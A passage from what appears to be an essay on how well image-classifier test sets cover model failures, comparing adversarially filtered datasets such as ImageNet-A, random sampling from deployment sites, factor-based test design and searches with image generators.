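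RTA-100 and LangAdv give no bound either, because people or a search algorithm chose their contents. For example, RTA-100 has no distant road signs because of how Azuma and Matsui staged their photographs, not because such signs are rare.

### Failures of models that don't exist yet

The most ambitious kind of coverage would include every way that models fail, but no fixed test set can guarantee this. A model could memorise the right answers for any finite set of images and be wrong about all others. A claim about future models therefore needs an assumption about how their errors resemble those of earlier models.

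Filtering against one model makes the gap systematic. ImageNet-A can't contain a photograph that either filter network recognised, so an error that a new model makes on such a photograph can't show up in the test. The dragonfly counts show how much this could matter. Imagine a new model that gets 90% of the photographs left by the basic filter right and 95% of those the filter removed. Its errors come to

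$$0.11\times10\%+0.89\times5\%=1.1\%+4.45\%$$

of all the downloads. About 80% of its mistakes are on photographs that the filter deleted. As models improve on what ResNet-50 found hard, a growing share of their remaining errors may lie outside the test.

Typographic attacks, which use misleading labels, often fool CLIP, but ImageNet-A's method of filtering photographs with ResNet-50 would have revealed little about them.

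Some engineers have tried to define this kind of coverage by counting how many of a network's units the test images activate. This measure adapts to each new model, but Wan and Wang cite an evaluation in which raising it didn't reliably help testers find defects.

Errors carry over between models to some extent. The best method in the table of 25 tests ran the combinations on which three other models had failed most often, using different photographs. It found about as many vulnerable questions as an order based on the target model's own past failures. After ten tests, it had found about 70% of the vulnerable questions, compared with about 30% for starting with the strongest damage. Past failures are therefore a good guide to where a similar model will fail. However, the models in this experiment were quite similar, since one of the three models used to choose the tests for each Qwen model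 was the other Qwen model. All the models were also tested on the same 400 combinations, so the experiment couldn't reveal a new type of failure.

### Sampling images from use

Of the usual remedies, only random sampling from the place where a system will work gives a direct estimate of its accuracy in use. Fang and others' study of six field datasets shows why the place matters, since progress on ImageNet hardly predicted progress on camera traps or leaf diseases.

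Random sampling takes a lot of work when a condition is rare. To collect 100 pictures of a condition that occurs once in 1,000 images, people would have to look through about 100,000. A harbour authority could reduce this work by using its weather log to find foggy hours, sampling those hours more heavily, and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. This works only for conditions that can be identified from a source other than the pictures. Each new site or season also needs a new sample.

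A developer often has to test a system before it has any users. For this case, Wiesbrock proposes describing the domain as a structured list of factors, giving each value a probability, stating how the factors depend on one another, and drawing test cases from the result. His example is a train that has to detect obstacles on the track. Stefani and colleagues suggest taking the probabilities from real data if possible, then simulations, then physical assumptions, and expert judgement only as a last resort. A test built this way represents the experts' idea of the track. If they put fog at 5% and the true share is 40%, the score will be wrong in the same way as before, and only real data can reveal the error.

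### Collecting new images against new models

Another approach is to repeat ImageNet-A's image selection process whenever better models appear. ImageNet-Hard and CounterAnimal come close to this. They used CLIP to select images and revealed weaknesses that were not apparent from CLIP's 71% accuracy on ImageNet-A.

But each round of filtering introduces its own bias. AlexNet beat CLIP on ImageNet-Hard, which reflects how the images were selected more than how good the two models are. One model's score in one round can't be meaningfully compared with another model's score in the next, because the images change with the filter. Filtering with several unrelated models reduces the dependence on any one of them, but keeps only images that are hard for all of them.

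Keeping some of the images that the filter removes would help. In the dragonfly example, a random 500 of the 72,488 removed photographs, with checked labels, could be used to measure a new model's accuracy on the 89% of downloads that were filtered out. Combined with a similar sample of the remaining photographs, they would give an estimate of accuracy on the whole collection. They would also reveal new errors on images that were easy for earlier models. This would take little work compared with the months that students spent choosing the 7,500 images.

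### Searching with an image generator

Generated images make rare conditions easy to include, because a foggy harbour is no harder to generate than a sunny one. A search can also find errors much faster than a fixed list of tests. In the 2024 experiment, the genetic search reached an error rate of about 85%, compared with 38% for combinatorial testing.

That comparison doesn't show that combinatorial testing is useless. A covering array aims to include each combination once, and there is no reason to expect that to raise the average error rate. Coverage depends on how many different weaknesses a method finds, but Zhu and colleagues report only the share of wrong answers. A search that found only fog could score 85%, while an array that found fog, glare and odd poses scored 38%. Their combinatorial baseline also used only 20 prompts per animal, which is too few to include all pairs if the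 lists have eight words each.

It would make sense to run a covering array first, to see which parts of the list cause errors, and then search within those parts. Even so, the result would cover descriptions rather than scenes. Conditions that are rare on the web may also be rare in the generator's training data, so the generator may draw them badly. People therefore need to check the labels and test any weakness found this way on enough real photographs to examine each word separately.
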